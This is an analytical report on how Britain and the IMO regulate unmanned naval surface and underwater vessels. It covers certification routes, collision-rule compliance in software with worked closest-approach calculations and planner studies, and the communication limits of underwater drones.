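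The approval to operate, formally called Approval to Authorise MOD Shipping, applies to the organisation that runs the boat. The regulator issues it once the accountable person has shown that the organisation's safety arrangements work. A boat may go to sea only if the organisation has this approval and the boat has its certificates. The accountable person also sets the operating envelope, and regulation 307 allows operations outside it only in exceptional circumstances, to carry out a defence task.

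These arrangements need little change for unmanned vessels. The harder problems are in the technical and seafaring rules.

### The principle of equivalence

The principle of equivalence applies when an unmanned vessel cannot comply with a rule directly because of its physical form or how it operates. On that wording, the expense of complying is not enough to justify using the principle. The project team works out what the rule is meant to achieve, proposes another way to achieve it, and shows that the result is at least as good as people would expect from a conventional crewed vessel. The evidence has to cover everything the vessel is meant to do and the emergencies its owners can reasonably foresee. If the substitute affects a key hazard, the team must record the substitute in the certification strategy and get the Naval Authority's agreement.

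The team must make the vessel as safe as a crewed one and also reduce risks until the expense and other drawbacks of reducing them further would outweigh the benefit. The regulator's glossary includes lost military capability among those drawbacks. A boat that is as safe as a crewed one could still fail certification if a cheap alarm would make it safer.

The substitute can be off the vessel. Under the guide, an unmanned vessel should detect and report a pollution leak, but a support ship can carry the clean-up equipment because the unmanned vessel may be unable to clean up the leak itself. Equivalence changes only the means of meeting a legal duty, unlike an exemption, which removes the duty.

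#### People in distress

Suppose a Beehive boat's camera shows three people clinging to a capsized yacht. The rescue duty is meant to save them, and a crewed boat would normally pull them aboard. The regulator interprets the duty as covering only ships "in a position to be able to provide assistance", which depends on their technical capability as well as their distance. In its view, the duty also does not specify the kind of help, so reporting the casualties and relaying messages can be enough. International law exempts warships from this rule, but the ministry's policy is to follow it wherever practicable.

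A radio relay helps a drowning person much less than a crew with a ladder, so the unmanned boat is not really equivalent and would fail a test that required it to do at least as well. The regulator avoids that result by interpreting the duty to rescue as limited to what each vessel can do. This is reasonable, since a crewed tanker in a storm may not be able to pick anyone up either. But it gives designers little reason to add a trailing line or a liferaft that the operator could release. The American Corsair's rescue of two aircrew in 2026 suggests that small unmanned boats can do more than relay messages.

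A stricter equivalence test would be more useful for detection, because the operator has to act only after becoming aware of an emergency. Sailors on deck might hear shouting from a yacht off to one side, while an operator whose cameras point forward could pass it without knowing. To serve the purpose of the rescue duty, sensors would have to notice people in the water about as reliably as a crew would, but the guide does not set this standard. For vessels that nobody is watching, it advises only that the ministry keep reviewing the technology with the duty in mind until the IMO gives direction.

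#### Watchkeeping ashore

The international convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW) is meant to ensure that competent people run a ship and keep a safe watch. Anyone aboard a British military vessel who helps operate it should hold an STCW qualification or an equivalent, however autonomous the vessel is. The guide is looser about operators in a control centre, for whom the organisation should consider the chapter on operators in a British industry code of practice. A naval body, the Operational Sea Training Authority, then assesses whether the operators are competent on that particular system.

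Applied literally, the seafarers' syllabus would train remote operators to launch lifeboats and fight engine-room fires, which they will never do from a desk ashore. They need to learn to notice when a camera image has frozen, allow for a delay between command and response, and hand the vessel over to another control station without a gap in control. The parts of the syllabus that still apply are mostly about judgment, such as reading traffic, anticipating what a fishing boat will do, and knowing when to call the commanding officer.

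One way to show equivalence would be to put remote operators and a conventional bridge team through the same simulated traffic and compare how early each noticed a danger and what they did about it. The comparison would need to include the fourth hour of a quiet night watch, because the convention also covers safe watchkeeping practice. It would also have to use the real number of boats per operator, which the guide does not limit.

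Civil regulators are working on the same problem. *Unmanned Marine Systems* (Mather, 2026), a transport minister's answer to Parliament, mentions a pilot framework for training remote operators.

### Foundation standards and special functions

The Naval Authority certifies unmanned boats without a separate rulebook. The project chooses a foundation standard, an existing code for the basic safety of a boat or ship, and adds "special functions", such as autonomy, for whatever that code does not cover. Assessors can then rely on familiar rules for matters such as hull strength and concentrate on the control system. A navy can use the same method to add remote control to an already certified boat.

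The choice of foundation also limits how autonomous the vessel may be, according to Bain.

| Type of craft | Foundation standard | Most autonomy allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Boat doing work that a civilian boat might do | Workboat Code Edition 3 | Degree 3 |
| Chartered ship or naval auxiliary | Merchant ship rules, such as SOLAS | Probably degree 2, since it is likely to need a crew |
| Boat with a specifically military role | Naval Boat Code | Up to degree 4, depending on the evidence |
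| Naval ship | Naval Ship Code, with parts of other standards if useful | Up to degree 4, depending on the evidence |

The Workboat Code is a civil code from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency for vessels up to 24 metres. The naval codes come from the International Naval Safety Association, a group of navies and classification societies whose surface ship committees Bain chairs. These codes are goal-based, meaning they set out what a vessel must achieve and let its owner propose how. For instance, a code might require the crew to be able to control a fire but not specify pumps and hoses.

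Under these limits, two boats with identical software could be allowed different degrees of autonomy. A harbour survey boat under the Workboat Code would be limited to degree 3, while an armed patrol boat under the Naval Boat Code could reach degree 4. It seems odd to allow more autonomy to the boat with the more dangerous job, but the likely explanation is that the Naval Authority has little room to adapt a civil code, whereas it can ask for whatever evidence it wants under a naval one. Given their operational role, the Beehive boats would probably come under the Naval Boat Code.

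Describing autonomy as an added function is slightly misleading, because removing the crew also takes something away from the foundation. Bain accepts that evidence from crewed vessels may therefore need reassessment, and that flexibility in choosing standards has sometimes produced unusual combinations. The further a project departs from its foundation, the more its safety case depends on a fresh assessment of the risks.

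By June 2025 the Naval Authority had used this approach to certify more than 50 boats at degree 3. That is about one in fifty of the small boats in its care, but enough to show that certifying remote control has become fairly ordinary. Bain gives no figure for degree 4.

### Three routes to degree 4

Bain describes three ways to get a certificate for a vessel that makes its own decisions. They differ mainly in what keeps other people safe: an empty sea, good sensors, or software that an independent assessor has tested.

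#### A cleared range

A vessel may operate autonomously if no third party is within 3 nautical miles, or if its owners can show that it keeps to a set time and predicted distance from its closest point of approach (CPA) to other traffic. If the vessel breaches the condition it relies on, an operator in the remote operations centre or a person aboard must be able to take direct control. This route suits early trials because the evidence concerns the vessel's separation from other traffic and a person's ability to take over more than the quality of the vessel's decisions.

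An unmanned boat and a yacht heading towards each other from three miles apart will meet in nine minutes if each is making 10 knots, and in just over two minutes if the boat is making 50 knots and the yacht 30. In that time the range staff have to spot the yacht, tell the operator, and give the operator clear enough information to steer by. A kayak or a small wooden boat may be well inside the three-mile limit before anyone sees it.

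The main weakness is that the fallback usually depends on the communications link. If the link fails just as an outside vessel enters the range, the unmanned vessel has traffic nearby and no operator, unless someone is aboard. A good record on a range cleared of traffic is also poor evidence of how the vessel would behave around other ships.

#### Proven performance among other traffic

A vessel can operate near other traffic if its owners demonstrate that it detects uncharted objects at an adequate range, calculates their closest point of approach, or both. It should detect them at least as far away as a person at the steering position of a crewed version could. The acceptable passing distance depends on the weather, the density of traffic, the vessels' speeds and characteristics, the angle between them, and any nearby hazards. The Naval Authority treats open water differently from narrow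 channels and traffic lanes, and tests how the system informs the coxswain and commanding officer. If the vessel is supervised, the fallback is for one of them to step in.

Matching a human lookout is a modest standard for a small boat. A person whose eyes are 2 metres above the water sees the horizon about 3 nautical miles away, compared with about 9 from a ship's bridge 20 metres up. Other mariners already accept that limit in crewed boats, so it is a fair measure of equivalence. But a human lookout also slows the boat when spray or fog hides the view, and detection range alone does not show that the software will do the same.

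Read literally, the "and/or" in Bain's wording means that a system could qualify by either detecting an object or determining its closest point of approach (CPA), without doing both. Neither ability shows that the vessel will then turn correctly, which is what the collision rules cover. The route's title also refers to supervised autonomy at degree 3, while its text allows degree 4 as well. If the vessel is safe because a coxswain is watching it, the evidence does not support operating it unsupervised.

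#### Independent assessment in simulation

An independent organisation recognised by the Naval Authority can test in simulation how the vessel applies the collision rules. It sends its report to the operator and the Naval Authority as evidence for the certificate. The report may limit the vessel to certain places or situations, but Bain says this method gives the operator "the maximum permissible freedom of operation". Developers can apply for the test at any stage.

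Assessors can test software on far more encounters in simulation than in a trial at sea. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the software mishandles fewer than one encounter in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. A boat that met another vessel every half hour would take around 20 months at sea, day and night, to collect them. A simulator can run them much faster and can include near-collisions that nobody would stage with real people.

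But the test results are only as reliable as the simulation. If its virtual fishing boats always follow the rules, the tests provide little evidence of how the vessel would respond to one that turns without warning. The simulation may also omit the effects on cameras of salt on a lens or low sun on the water. Bain does not describe a separate fallback for this route, so safety depends on the limits in the report and on the vessel's ability to recognise when it has reached them. As with the American vessels, a software update can make the test results out of date.

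The three routes would be stronger if combined. Trials on a cleared range could supply real sensor data to check the simulator, and supervised voyages could reveal situations that the simulator's designers had not thought of. Bain, however, presents the routes as alternatives.

### Industry's complaint

The Society of Maritime Industries, the sector's trade association, called the present rules "not fit for purpose" in its *Review of Legislation Governing Autonomous Systems*, submitted to the government in March 2026. Its members reported waiting three to six months for regulators to clarify how a trial could proceed. One member spent a six-figure sum on rework after an authority changed its expectations for software late in the project. Some defence projects had to obtain full commercial certification before sea trials, even in controlled waters. The society also said that the Workboat Code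 made some survey and experimental boats under 7 metres uneconomic to operate, and that companies had moved trials abroad.

These are anonymous accounts from companies that would save money under lighter rules, and the submission does not show how common the problems are. The accounts are plausible, though, and the Westminster Brief's *Uncrewed Defence Systems* records a similar complaint about the Workboat Code, made in Parliament by Rebecca Smith, whose constituency includes several firms in the business.

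The society's best argument is that an unmanned boat has no crew to protect, so its rules should deal only with the risk to others. That would justify dropping many requirements for accommodation and escape, but not ignoring small boats altogether, because a two-tonne boat at 30 knots has about as much kinetic energy as a small car at 45 miles per hour.

Bain replies that nobody need fear the regulator, because standards can be tailored. If a requirement serves no purpose on a particular vessel, the project can propose removing it and explain why. Developers can also discuss ideas with officials early, in what he calls a sandbox, without committing themselves. For now, the Naval Authority insists that a vessel that endangers other mariners must follow the collision rules, with a competent coxswain overseeing it. It also insists that the standards that protect life apply whenever someone,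 such as a mechanic, goes aboard.

This answers the complaint for boats that the Navy already controls and wants for a military role. It helps a company with its own prototype much less, because the company usually has to satisfy the civil agency, and Bain himself says that projects have limited freedom to tailor the Workboat Code. The two sides are partly talking about different regulators. The Society of Maritime Industries' *Unlocking the UK's Maritime Autonomy Opportunity* even cites the naval use of safety cases as an established example of the risk-based approach that the association wants from civil regulators.

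Tailoring also creates paperwork, because someone has to justify in writing the removal of each requirement. Bain acknowledges that small companies can struggle with the volume and complexity of this work. A large shipbuilder has staff for it, but a start-up with a dozen engineers may find it quicker to fit the unnecessary equipment.

Earlier entry on the defence register could help. The ministry's agreement with the civil agency already places warships under construction outside merchant shipping law if they are on that register. But a warship that sails for trials with a commercial crew temporarily counts as an ordinary government vessel, and the civil agency takes an interest in the safety of the people aboard. The agreement does not explain how this works when the commercial crew is in a control room and no one is on the ship.

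### What ministers have left open

The 2026 regulations changed how vessels enter and leave the register, but the Defence Maritime Regulator's *Issue of DSA02-DMR Defence Maritime Regulations 2026 edition* (2025) lists no changes specific to autonomy. The main guidance still dates from 2024 and gives 2028 as the expected date for a mandatory IMO code, which IMO now plans for 2032.

The definition of autonomy is also unsettled. In the 2024 guide, an autonomous system decides how to reach its goals from what it learns about its surroundings. In the regulator's November 2025 glossary, autonomy means only that a vessel can operate without human intervention. A boat that follows a programmed course without sensing its surroundings would be autonomous under the glossary but not under the guide. The published glossary entry still contains a drafter's query: "Do we need to say where it comes from?"

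The rules on salvage have a more practical gap. If a Beehive boat lost its link and a fishing crew towed it in, the crew might claim a reward for saving a vessel. The guide tells commanders not to sign the standard salvage contract unless refusing would lead to the loss of the vessel or of life, but an empty boat has nobody aboard to refuse a tow. When the regulator issued the guide, it was still waiting for legal advice on whether an unresponsive craft counts as a vessel or as equipment under salvage rules.

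The regulator's powers are also under review. Pollard (2025), in *Defence Safety Authority*, said that officials would present options for strengthening its mandate by April 2026. In September 2026 an MP asked what progress the ministry had made since July on regulating and classifying unmanned surface vessels. Pollard announced no decision but replied that work continued "to implement and inform the current regulatory and classification framework" (Allison, 2026, *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*).

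The government has been more specific about trials. It asked for evidence on the rules in February 2026, and its Regulating for Growth Bill would allow tests under relaxed conditions with a regulator monitoring them, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told*. That could shorten the delays before a first trial, which companies complain about. It would not alone settle how much evidence a vessel needs for everyday service at degree 4, or which software updates should require another assessment. The Society of Maritime Industries wants fresh assessments only when an update affects safety functions, operating limits or the assumptions about remote supervision. That test is sensible in principle, but when software interprets camera images, a developer may not know which of these an update has affected until it is retested.

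## Whether a machine can follow the collision rules

Britain's Naval Authority requires any unmanned vessel that could endanger other mariners to follow the COLREGs, so programmers have to turn the rules into software. A computer handles the geometry in the rules better than a tired officer does, but the rules also use terms such as "good seamanship" and "ample time", which the drafters left to the experience of the person on watch.

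Under Rule 1, the COLREGs apply to all vessels on the high seas and connected waters, both naval and commercial. The rule allows governments to give warships extra signal lights, but it does not excuse warships from keeping a lookout or giving way.

### What can be computed

Rule 5, as printed in NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". Under Rule 8, any action to avoid a collision must be positive, made in ample time and large enough for the other vessel's watchkeeper to notice. A series of small course changes is poor practice because the watchkeeper may not notice them.

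Rule 15 covers two power-driven vessels whose paths cross. The vessel that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. Rule 16 requires this "give-way" vessel to act early and substantially. Under Rule 17, the other vessel "stands on", holding its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict where it will be. The stand-on vessel may act once the give-way vessel is clearly failing to do so, and must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

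Rule 18 ranks vessels mainly by how freely they can manoeuvre. An ordinary power-driven vessel must keep clear of sailing vessels, vessels engaged in fishing, vessels whose work restricts their movement, and vessels "not under command", which cannot manoeuvre properly because something exceptional has happened.

Under Rule 2, obeying the other rules does not excuse a crew that neglects the ordinary precautions of seamen, and a vessel may have to depart from those rules to avoid immediate danger.

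| Rule | What software can calculate | What calls for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 2, responsibility | Whether each manoeuvre that the other rules allow would end in a collision | What a careful seaman would do, and when danger is immediate |
| 5, lookout | How far away the sensors detect a given object | Whether the lookout is good enough for the conditions |
| 8, avoiding action | The passing distance that each turn would produce | How early is "ample" and what distance is safe |
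| 15 and 16, crossing and giving way | Which side the other vessel is on, and whether a turn would cross its bow | Whether the meeting is a crossing or nearly head-on |
| 17, standing on | When a turn by the other vessel would come too late | When it is apparent that the other vessel is not acting |
| 18, priorities | Who gives way, once the type of each vessel is clear | What type of vessel the other one is |

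Even the entries that look easy require the software to recognize what another vessel is doing. A boat towing a trawl has priority under Rule 18, but one trailing trolling lines does not, because trolling lines do not hamper its movements. The software has to use a camera image, perhaps taken at dusk, to tell the two apart.

The machine also has to work out which rules apply. Rules 11 to 18 cover only vessels in sight of one another, which according to NOAA means that one "can be observed visually from the other". In fog, a separate rule applies and neither vessel stands on. Suppose an unmanned ship's thermal camera detects a freighter through haze that hides both ships from human eyes. If the software treats the thermal image as sight, it may hold its course as the stand-on vessel, while the freighter's officer, who sees only a radar echo, follows the rule for fog.

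### The closest point of approach

The calculation behind most collision software is short. Let **r** be the other vessel's position relative to one's own, and **v** its velocity relative to one's own (its velocity minus one's own velocity). If both vessels hold course and speed, the time until they are closest is

*t* = −(**r**·**v**) / |**v**|²

and the distance between them at that moment is |**r** + **v***t*|. The dot product **r**·**v** is the product of the two eastward components plus the product of the two northward ones. A negative *t* means that the vessels are already moving apart.

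Suppose one's own ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship, 3 nautical miles east and 3 nautical miles north of it, is heading west at 12 knots. With the east component first, **r** is (3, 3). The other ship's velocity is (−12, 0) and one's own is (0, 12), so **v** is (−12, −12). The dot product is −72 and |**v**|² is 288, so *t* is 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes. In that time the relative position changes by (−3, −3), so the distance falls to zero and the ships collide.

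The other ship is to starboard, so one's own ship must give way. If one's own ship immediately turns 60 degrees to starboard at the same speed, **v** becomes about (−22.4, −6). The ships are then closest after nine and a half minutes, about 2.1 miles apart.

A turn of 60 degrees to port would also produce a closest approach of 2.1 miles. But it would take the ship across the other's bow, which it should avoid under Rule 15, and the ships would stay close for much longer, reaching their closest approach only after 35 minutes. The formula does not distinguish between the two turns, so the programmer has to add the rule separately.

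In this encounter, the passing distance is always half the range at which the starboard turn begins. The table does not account for the time the ship takes to turn.

| Range when the turn begins | Time left before the collision | Closest approach after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 miles | 15 minutes | 2.1 miles |
| 3 miles | 10.6 minutes | 1.5 miles |
| 2 miles | 7.1 minutes | 1 mile |
| 1 mile | 3.5 minutes | 0.5 miles |

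A remote operator whose alarm sounds at 3 miles, the distance Britain uses for trials on cleared ranges, therefore has about 10.6 minutes to prevent the collision. That is plenty for someone already watching this ship. If the operator is busy with another vessel and takes five minutes to understand the situation, the two ships will pass about 0.8 miles apart. With an immediate turn of only 10 degrees, they would pass less than 0.4 miles apart, which is one reason Rule 8 calls for large alterations.

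The answer is also only as accurate as the estimate of the other ship's movements. If the sensors put its course 5 degrees too far north, the same formula predicts that the ships will miss each other by about 340 metres, even though they are going to collide.

### Turning rules into constraints

One way to encode the rules is to restrict the velocities the software may choose, as Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) do in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*. Their planner calculates the time and distance of the closest approach to each nearby vessel and ignores vessels that pose no threat. For each remaining vessel, it calculates the cone of velocities that would lead to a collision. If the COLREGs call for a turn to starboard, the planner permits only velocities on the starboard side of the cone. It then picks the permitted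 velocity closest to the one the ship would otherwise take. The same calculation treats shallow water as a set of circles to avoid.

When sensor data on another vessel's position or speed are uncertain, the planner widens the cone. If no velocity satisfies every constraint, it stops the ship. Rule 8 allows stopping, but a ship with the duty to stand on should hold its speed, and a stationary ship can still be in another vessel's way. The planner has so far run only in simulation.

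The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has tested a different design on the water. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) treats the COLREGs as preferences. For each nearby vessel, the software scores possible courses and speeds, giving better scores to manoeuvres that the rules favour. It combines these with scores for the boat's mission and picks the best overall option. This finds sensible compromises, but can make the boat less safe when several goals compete. The boat may also be too slow to carry out a good decision.

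The team therefore put a safety filter between the decision and the motors. The filter calculates the margin *h* = *d*² − *R*², where *d* is the distance to the other boat and *R* is a safety radius, 15 metres for the small boats. It limits the rate at which *h* can shrink, per second, to the current value of *h*. Two boats 20 metres apart may close at up to 4.4 metres per second, which hardly restricts boats this slow. At 16 metres the limit is about 1 metre per second, and at 15 metres they may not close at all. The filter calculates for the worst possible move by the other boat, then changes the planned thrust and rudder only as much as needed to stay within the limit.

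Paine and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulated "joust", in which boats start around a circle 64 metres wide and all cross to the opposite side at once. A distance between boats of under 10 metres counted as a near miss, and one under 3 metres as a collision.

| Method | Collisions per 100,000 encounters | Near misses | Extra distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLREGs preferences only | 34 | 929 | 3.6% |
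| Safety filter only | 0 | 174 | 25% |
| Both | 0 | 13 | 5.4% |

The filter prevented every collision in these runs even without the COLREGs, but adding them cut near misses by more than 90% and removed most of the detours. Boats have less need to dodge when each can predict which side the others will pass on.

The joust is much harder than ordinary traffic, so its 34 collisions in 100,000 encounters do not predict the collision rate for a ship at sea. Even 100,000 independent, realistic encounters without a collision would be consistent with a true rate of about three per 100,000.

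### Several vessels at once

The crossing and overtaking rules each cover an encounter between two vessels, and they can conflict when a third is involved. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ship being overtaken by one vessel while another crosses from starboard. The ship must hold its course for the overtaking vessel and turn to starboard for the crossing one. Rule 2 puts avoiding a collision ahead of both duties but does not specify which of them to break.

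An experienced officer would check where the overtaking vessel was, perhaps call it by radio, and then slow down or turn early. A programmer has to set the priorities beforehand. Many planners do this by giving each duty a numerical weight and adding up the results, so a small change in one weight can change the manoeuvre in ways that are hard to trace.

Lercher and colleagues use a partial ranking instead. A regulator states which concerns outrank others, with collision avoidance at the top, and may leave some pairs unranked. The software ranks one plan above another only if, for every concern on which the first plan does worse, it does better on a more important one. Manufacturers can add their own goals lower in the ranking, such as saving fuel, without making an illegal plan acceptable. The vessels then adjust their plans to one another until no vessel can do better by changing only its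 own plan.

The team tried this on seven encounters of two to four vessels. The software still broke rules in some of them, but for each breach it could show either that a conflicting duty of equal or higher standing had forced it or that no available manoeuvre would have complied. That would help investigators explain the ship's turns after an accident. But seven encounters are too few to establish how often the method would fail, and somebody with authority would still have to rank the duties. The IMO has not issued a ranking, so two navies could program different responses to the same three-ship encounter.

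### Poor perception

All these planners depend on estimates of where other vessels are and how they are moving. The usual safeguard is to keep a greater distance when the estimate is uncertain, but this fails if the software miscalculates that uncertainty.

Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, deliberately created this fault in simulations of a 2-metre boat crossing a square 32 metres wide with three to six other vessels. For three seconds in each run, the position and speed data were two seconds old and typical errors were ten times larger than normal, but the tracking software still processed the data as if its accuracy were normal.

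The boat learned by trial and error. Its training gave less weight to experience gathered while the tracker's accuracy estimates did not match its actual errors. The boat reached its goal in 91.4 per cent of runs and collided in 8.5 per cent. The next best learning method succeeded in 86.1 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. A conventional planner that predicted the vessels' paths and optimised its route under the COLREGs succeeded in 33.6 per cent and collided in 61 per cent. It took about 0.3 seconds per decision, three times the simulation's update interval.

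With a safety filter added and ten other vessels in the square, the success rate was 82 per cent. For a 180-foot ship, the equivalent area would be less than half a nautical mile across, and no prudent captain would enter such a crowd at speed. But one run in twelve ended in a collision after a three-second fault, which shows that avoiding collisions depends heavily on the system recognising bad data. The filter's mathematical guarantee holds only if its assumptions about the errors are correct.

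The simulation also covered only part of the COLREGs. It nudged the boat to starboard when the boat met a vessel head-on or had to give way to a crossing one. Rule 14, on head-on meetings, does not give an angle separating the two cases, so the programmers set the boundary at 5 degrees either side of the bow. They blended the response across it so that a fluctuating measurement would not make the boat swerve.

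### Sailors who break the rules

A crewed vessel may fail to give way because its officer is asleep, busy with nets or sure that the small grey boat will move. Rule 17 lets the stand-on vessel act, but only once the failure is apparent. In the worked example, the stand-on ship would have to judge how long to hold its course while the give-way ship kept coming from the south. At half a mile, with less than two minutes left, even an instant 60-degree turn by the give-way ship would leave a gap of only a quarter of a mile.

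In a test on the water by Paine and colleagues, three different unmanned boats, the largest 16 feet long, jousted for about an hour with a small boat whose human driver deliberately broke the rules and steered as straight as possible. All the boats avoided one another, though in one round that used only the filter, the largest boat made several sharp turns before getting clear.

The trial is encouraging about stubborn drivers, but it involved only one driver and slow boats. It did not test lookout, because the filter relies on each boat having the others' positions. The filter also relies on the boat being able to move out of the way at least as fast as the other can approach. A medium unmanned ship facing a 50-knot speedboat cannot do that, so the filter can provide only a best-effort response.

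An unmanned boat that always assumes other vessels will break the rules can also encourage them to do so. If fishermen learn that such boats always swerve, some will stop giving way to them, and an opponent could force one off its route without touching it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the other vessels held their courses regardless, which represents crews who don't notice the boat but not crews who exploit its caution.

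### "Not under command" after a lost link

A vessel not under command shows two red lights, one above the other, at night and two black balls by day. If it is moving through the water, it also shows its ordinary side and stern lights at night. The signal means other ships should keep clear. "Command" here does not refer to whether an officer is in charge, so a warship can show the signal without giving up its claim to have a commander.

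A vessel is "not under command" if something exceptional has left it unable to manoeuvre as the rules require and therefore unable to keep out of the way. A remotely steered boat with no navigation software meets this definition when its link fails, because nobody can use the rudder even if it still works. The boat should switch on the lights automatically, since its operators can no longer send the command, and it needs a mechanism to hoist the black balls. The rules exempt most vessels under 12 metres, including many naval drones, from showing these signals, though such a boat would be safer with them.

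A ship that can navigate itself, however, can still manoeuvre after losing contact with its operators, as long as its sensors and software can detect traffic, apply the rules and turn the ship. It is "not under command" only in the everyday sense, so it should keep its normal lights and give way as usual. If it showed two red lights, other ships would give it priority it has no right to, and mariners would learn to distrust the signal.

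A ship that loses only part of its ability is a harder case. Suppose its communications link has failed and salt has covered its cameras, but its radar and rudder still work. It can turn but may not be able to tell a yacht from a buoy. If it can no longer follow the rules reliably, it should sensibly slow down or stop where that is safe, and show the signal for a vessel not under command. This should apply only to faults that arise during the voyage. If an owner sends out a ship whose software could never avoid traffic, the failure is not an exceptional circumstance, and Rule 2 would hold the owner responsible.

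Navies have a further reason to dislike the signal in wartime, because it shows an enemy which vessels have lost contact. Some naval work does give a vessel priority, whether or not it has a crew. Rule 3 lists mine clearance, refuelling under way and launching aircraft as work that restricts a vessel's movements, but it does not list being uncrewed.

### What the IMO Code adds

IMO's voluntary Code for autonomous ships, included in the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), requires ships under the Code to comply with the COLREGs. It gives them no "privilege over conventional ships", so other vessels need not give way to a ship just because a computer is steering it.

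The Code requires a human master. Only one master may be responsible at any moment, although several may take turns during a voyage. The master must be on the ship if anyone else is. The master must also approve a voyage plan, and any change to it, before the navigation software may use it. People must be able to override the software immediately, by simple means that are independent of it.

These provisions assume a working link. The Code says that operating without any human interaction "has limitations" and that operators should always be ready to take over. Neither the navigation chapter nor the connectivity chapter mentions the signals for a vessel not under command, so designers have to decide whether a ship in its fallback state should show them.

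The Code is stricter than British practice about simulation, which can form part of the evidence for approval but should not replace full-scale testing. Bain's third route to a British certificate, by contrast, relies on an independent assessment in simulation. The Code's suggested template for describing a ship's limits also includes a maximum traffic density, such as a set number of ships within six nautical miles. Such a limit would suit planners whose performance declines as traffic increases.

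The Code excludes warships, but their duties under the COLREGs still apply. Navies may copy the Code anyway, because it is the most detailed international text available and the merchant ships around them will increasingly follow it.

The mandatory version of the Code, planned for 2032, may be delayed. According to IMO, several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and proposed 2036, and the working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious. The group also ran out of time to design the scheme for collecting experience from ships using the voluntary Code, and left that work to the committee's session in December 2026.

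### Whether to amend the COLREGs

The case for amending the rules starts with Rule 5, which requires a lookout by "sight and hearing", a phrase that suggests human senses. Rule 2 refers to the ordinary practice of seamen, but uncrewed ships have not operated long enough to establish one. The rules also leave conflicts among three or more vessels to judgment, which software cannot exercise unless someone has set the priorities.

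Amendment is certainly possible. IMO has adopted 86 amendments, the latest in 2014, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Rules of the Road*.

However, most of the rules place their duties on "every vessel" and do not specify where its people must be. Rule 5 can be read as requiring a full appraisal of the situation, which an operator or a computer could make using cameras and microphones. This reading is reasonable if the equipment performs as well as a lookout, including at detecting sounds such as a fog signal or a shout. The IMO Code takes the same general approach, leaving the COLREGs unchanged and requiring autonomous ships to meet them.

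Separate steering rules for unmanned ships would be a mistake, because a watchkeeper who saw lights at night would have to work out whether the ship had a crew before deciding who should give way. The MIT results also suggest that machines do better when everyone follows the same conventions.

The case for a distinguishing light is stronger, because it would warn other mariners that nobody is on the bridge to answer a shout or a wave. The light might also encourage some of them to bully the ship. Navies could try it without an amendment, because Rule 1 lets governments prescribe additional signal lights for "ships of war". Relying on that rule would again raise the question of whether the unmanned vessel is a warship.

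The remaining gaps concern interpretation more than the rules themselves. Designers need to know whether a thermal image counts as sight, which fallback states justify the two red lights, and which duty takes priority when two conflict. After collecting evidence from ships in service, the IMO could answer these questions in guidance, without requiring fishing skippers to learn a new set of rules.

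## Underwater vehicles out of contact

An unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) on a long mission spends most of its time out of contact even when everything works, whereas a lost link on a surface vessel is a fault. Navies are used to silence from crewed submarines, which avoid transmitting to escape detection. But a submarine captain who receives no new orders can still work out what headquarters would want.

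### Radio, sound and time alone

Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave that enters it sets up currents and quickly loses energy. The strength of the signal falls to 37 per cent over a distance, in metres, of roughly

*δ* = 250 / √*f*

where *f* is the frequency in hertz.

| Frequency | Use | Distance for a fall to 37% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 megahertz | Military satellite links | Under 2 centimetres |
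| 20 kilohertz | Broadcasts to submarines | 1.8 metres |
| 76 hertz | A former US signal to deep submarines | 29 metres |

A 20-kilohertz broadcast reaches a receiver 10 metres down with about 1/80,000 of the power it had just below the surface. Navies can still use it because they transmit from enormous antennas ashore. A submarine or UUV can listen, but it has no room for an antenna large enough to send a reply. A 76-hertz signal went deeper but took about 15 minutes to send three letters.

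Sound travels much further underwater than radio does, but at only about 1,500 metres per second. An acoustic modem might send 5,000 bits per second over a few kilometres, so a one-megabyte photograph would take 27 minutes. Water absorbs high-pitched sound faster than low, so longer links have to use lower frequencies, which carry less data. At 50 bits per second the same photograph would take almost two days, though a short status report would take only seconds. Operators 100 kilometres away would wait more than two minutes for the answer to any question, so they could not steer the vehicle by hand. An enemy who picks up the sound also learns that something is there.

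A UUV has to surface to send much information. *Employment Considerations in the Use of Unmanned Undersea Vehicles* (Tokarick, 2005) describes the US Navy's plan for vehicles that would run submerged and independently for tens to hundreds of hours, surfacing mainly for launch, recovery and data transfer. The largest class was to last well over 400 hours, long enough to travel 1,200 nautical miles at 3 knots.

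Satellite navigation signals don't reach a submerged vehicle, so it has to estimate its position from its own speed and heading, or by timing sounds from beacons. The Royal Navy (2025) reports that Britain took an optical atomic clock to sea in its Excalibur UUV in 2025, the first such trial in an underwater vessel. Precise timing helps with beacons, since an error of a thousandth of a second shifts the measured distance by 1.5 metres, but a clock alone can't detect a current pushing the vehicle sideways.

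### Excalibur and Ghost Shark

Excalibur, at 12 metres long and 19 tonnes, is the largest UUV the Royal Navy has tried. The navy took it over from the Submarine Delivery Agency in December 2025 (Barton, *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy*). On 13 September 2026 it fired a US Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo at a test range in Scotland. *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) describes a proof of concept with an exercise torpedo, in which engineers tested the mechanical, electrical and software connections between weapon and vehicle. The trial did not settle who may release a weapon from a vehicle that is out of contact.

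Excalibur is a testbed. According to *Britain calls in industry for fleet of drone submarines* (Allison, 2026), the Royal Navy has only begun talking to industry about a later vehicle, the Type 93, and has not yet set a requirement.

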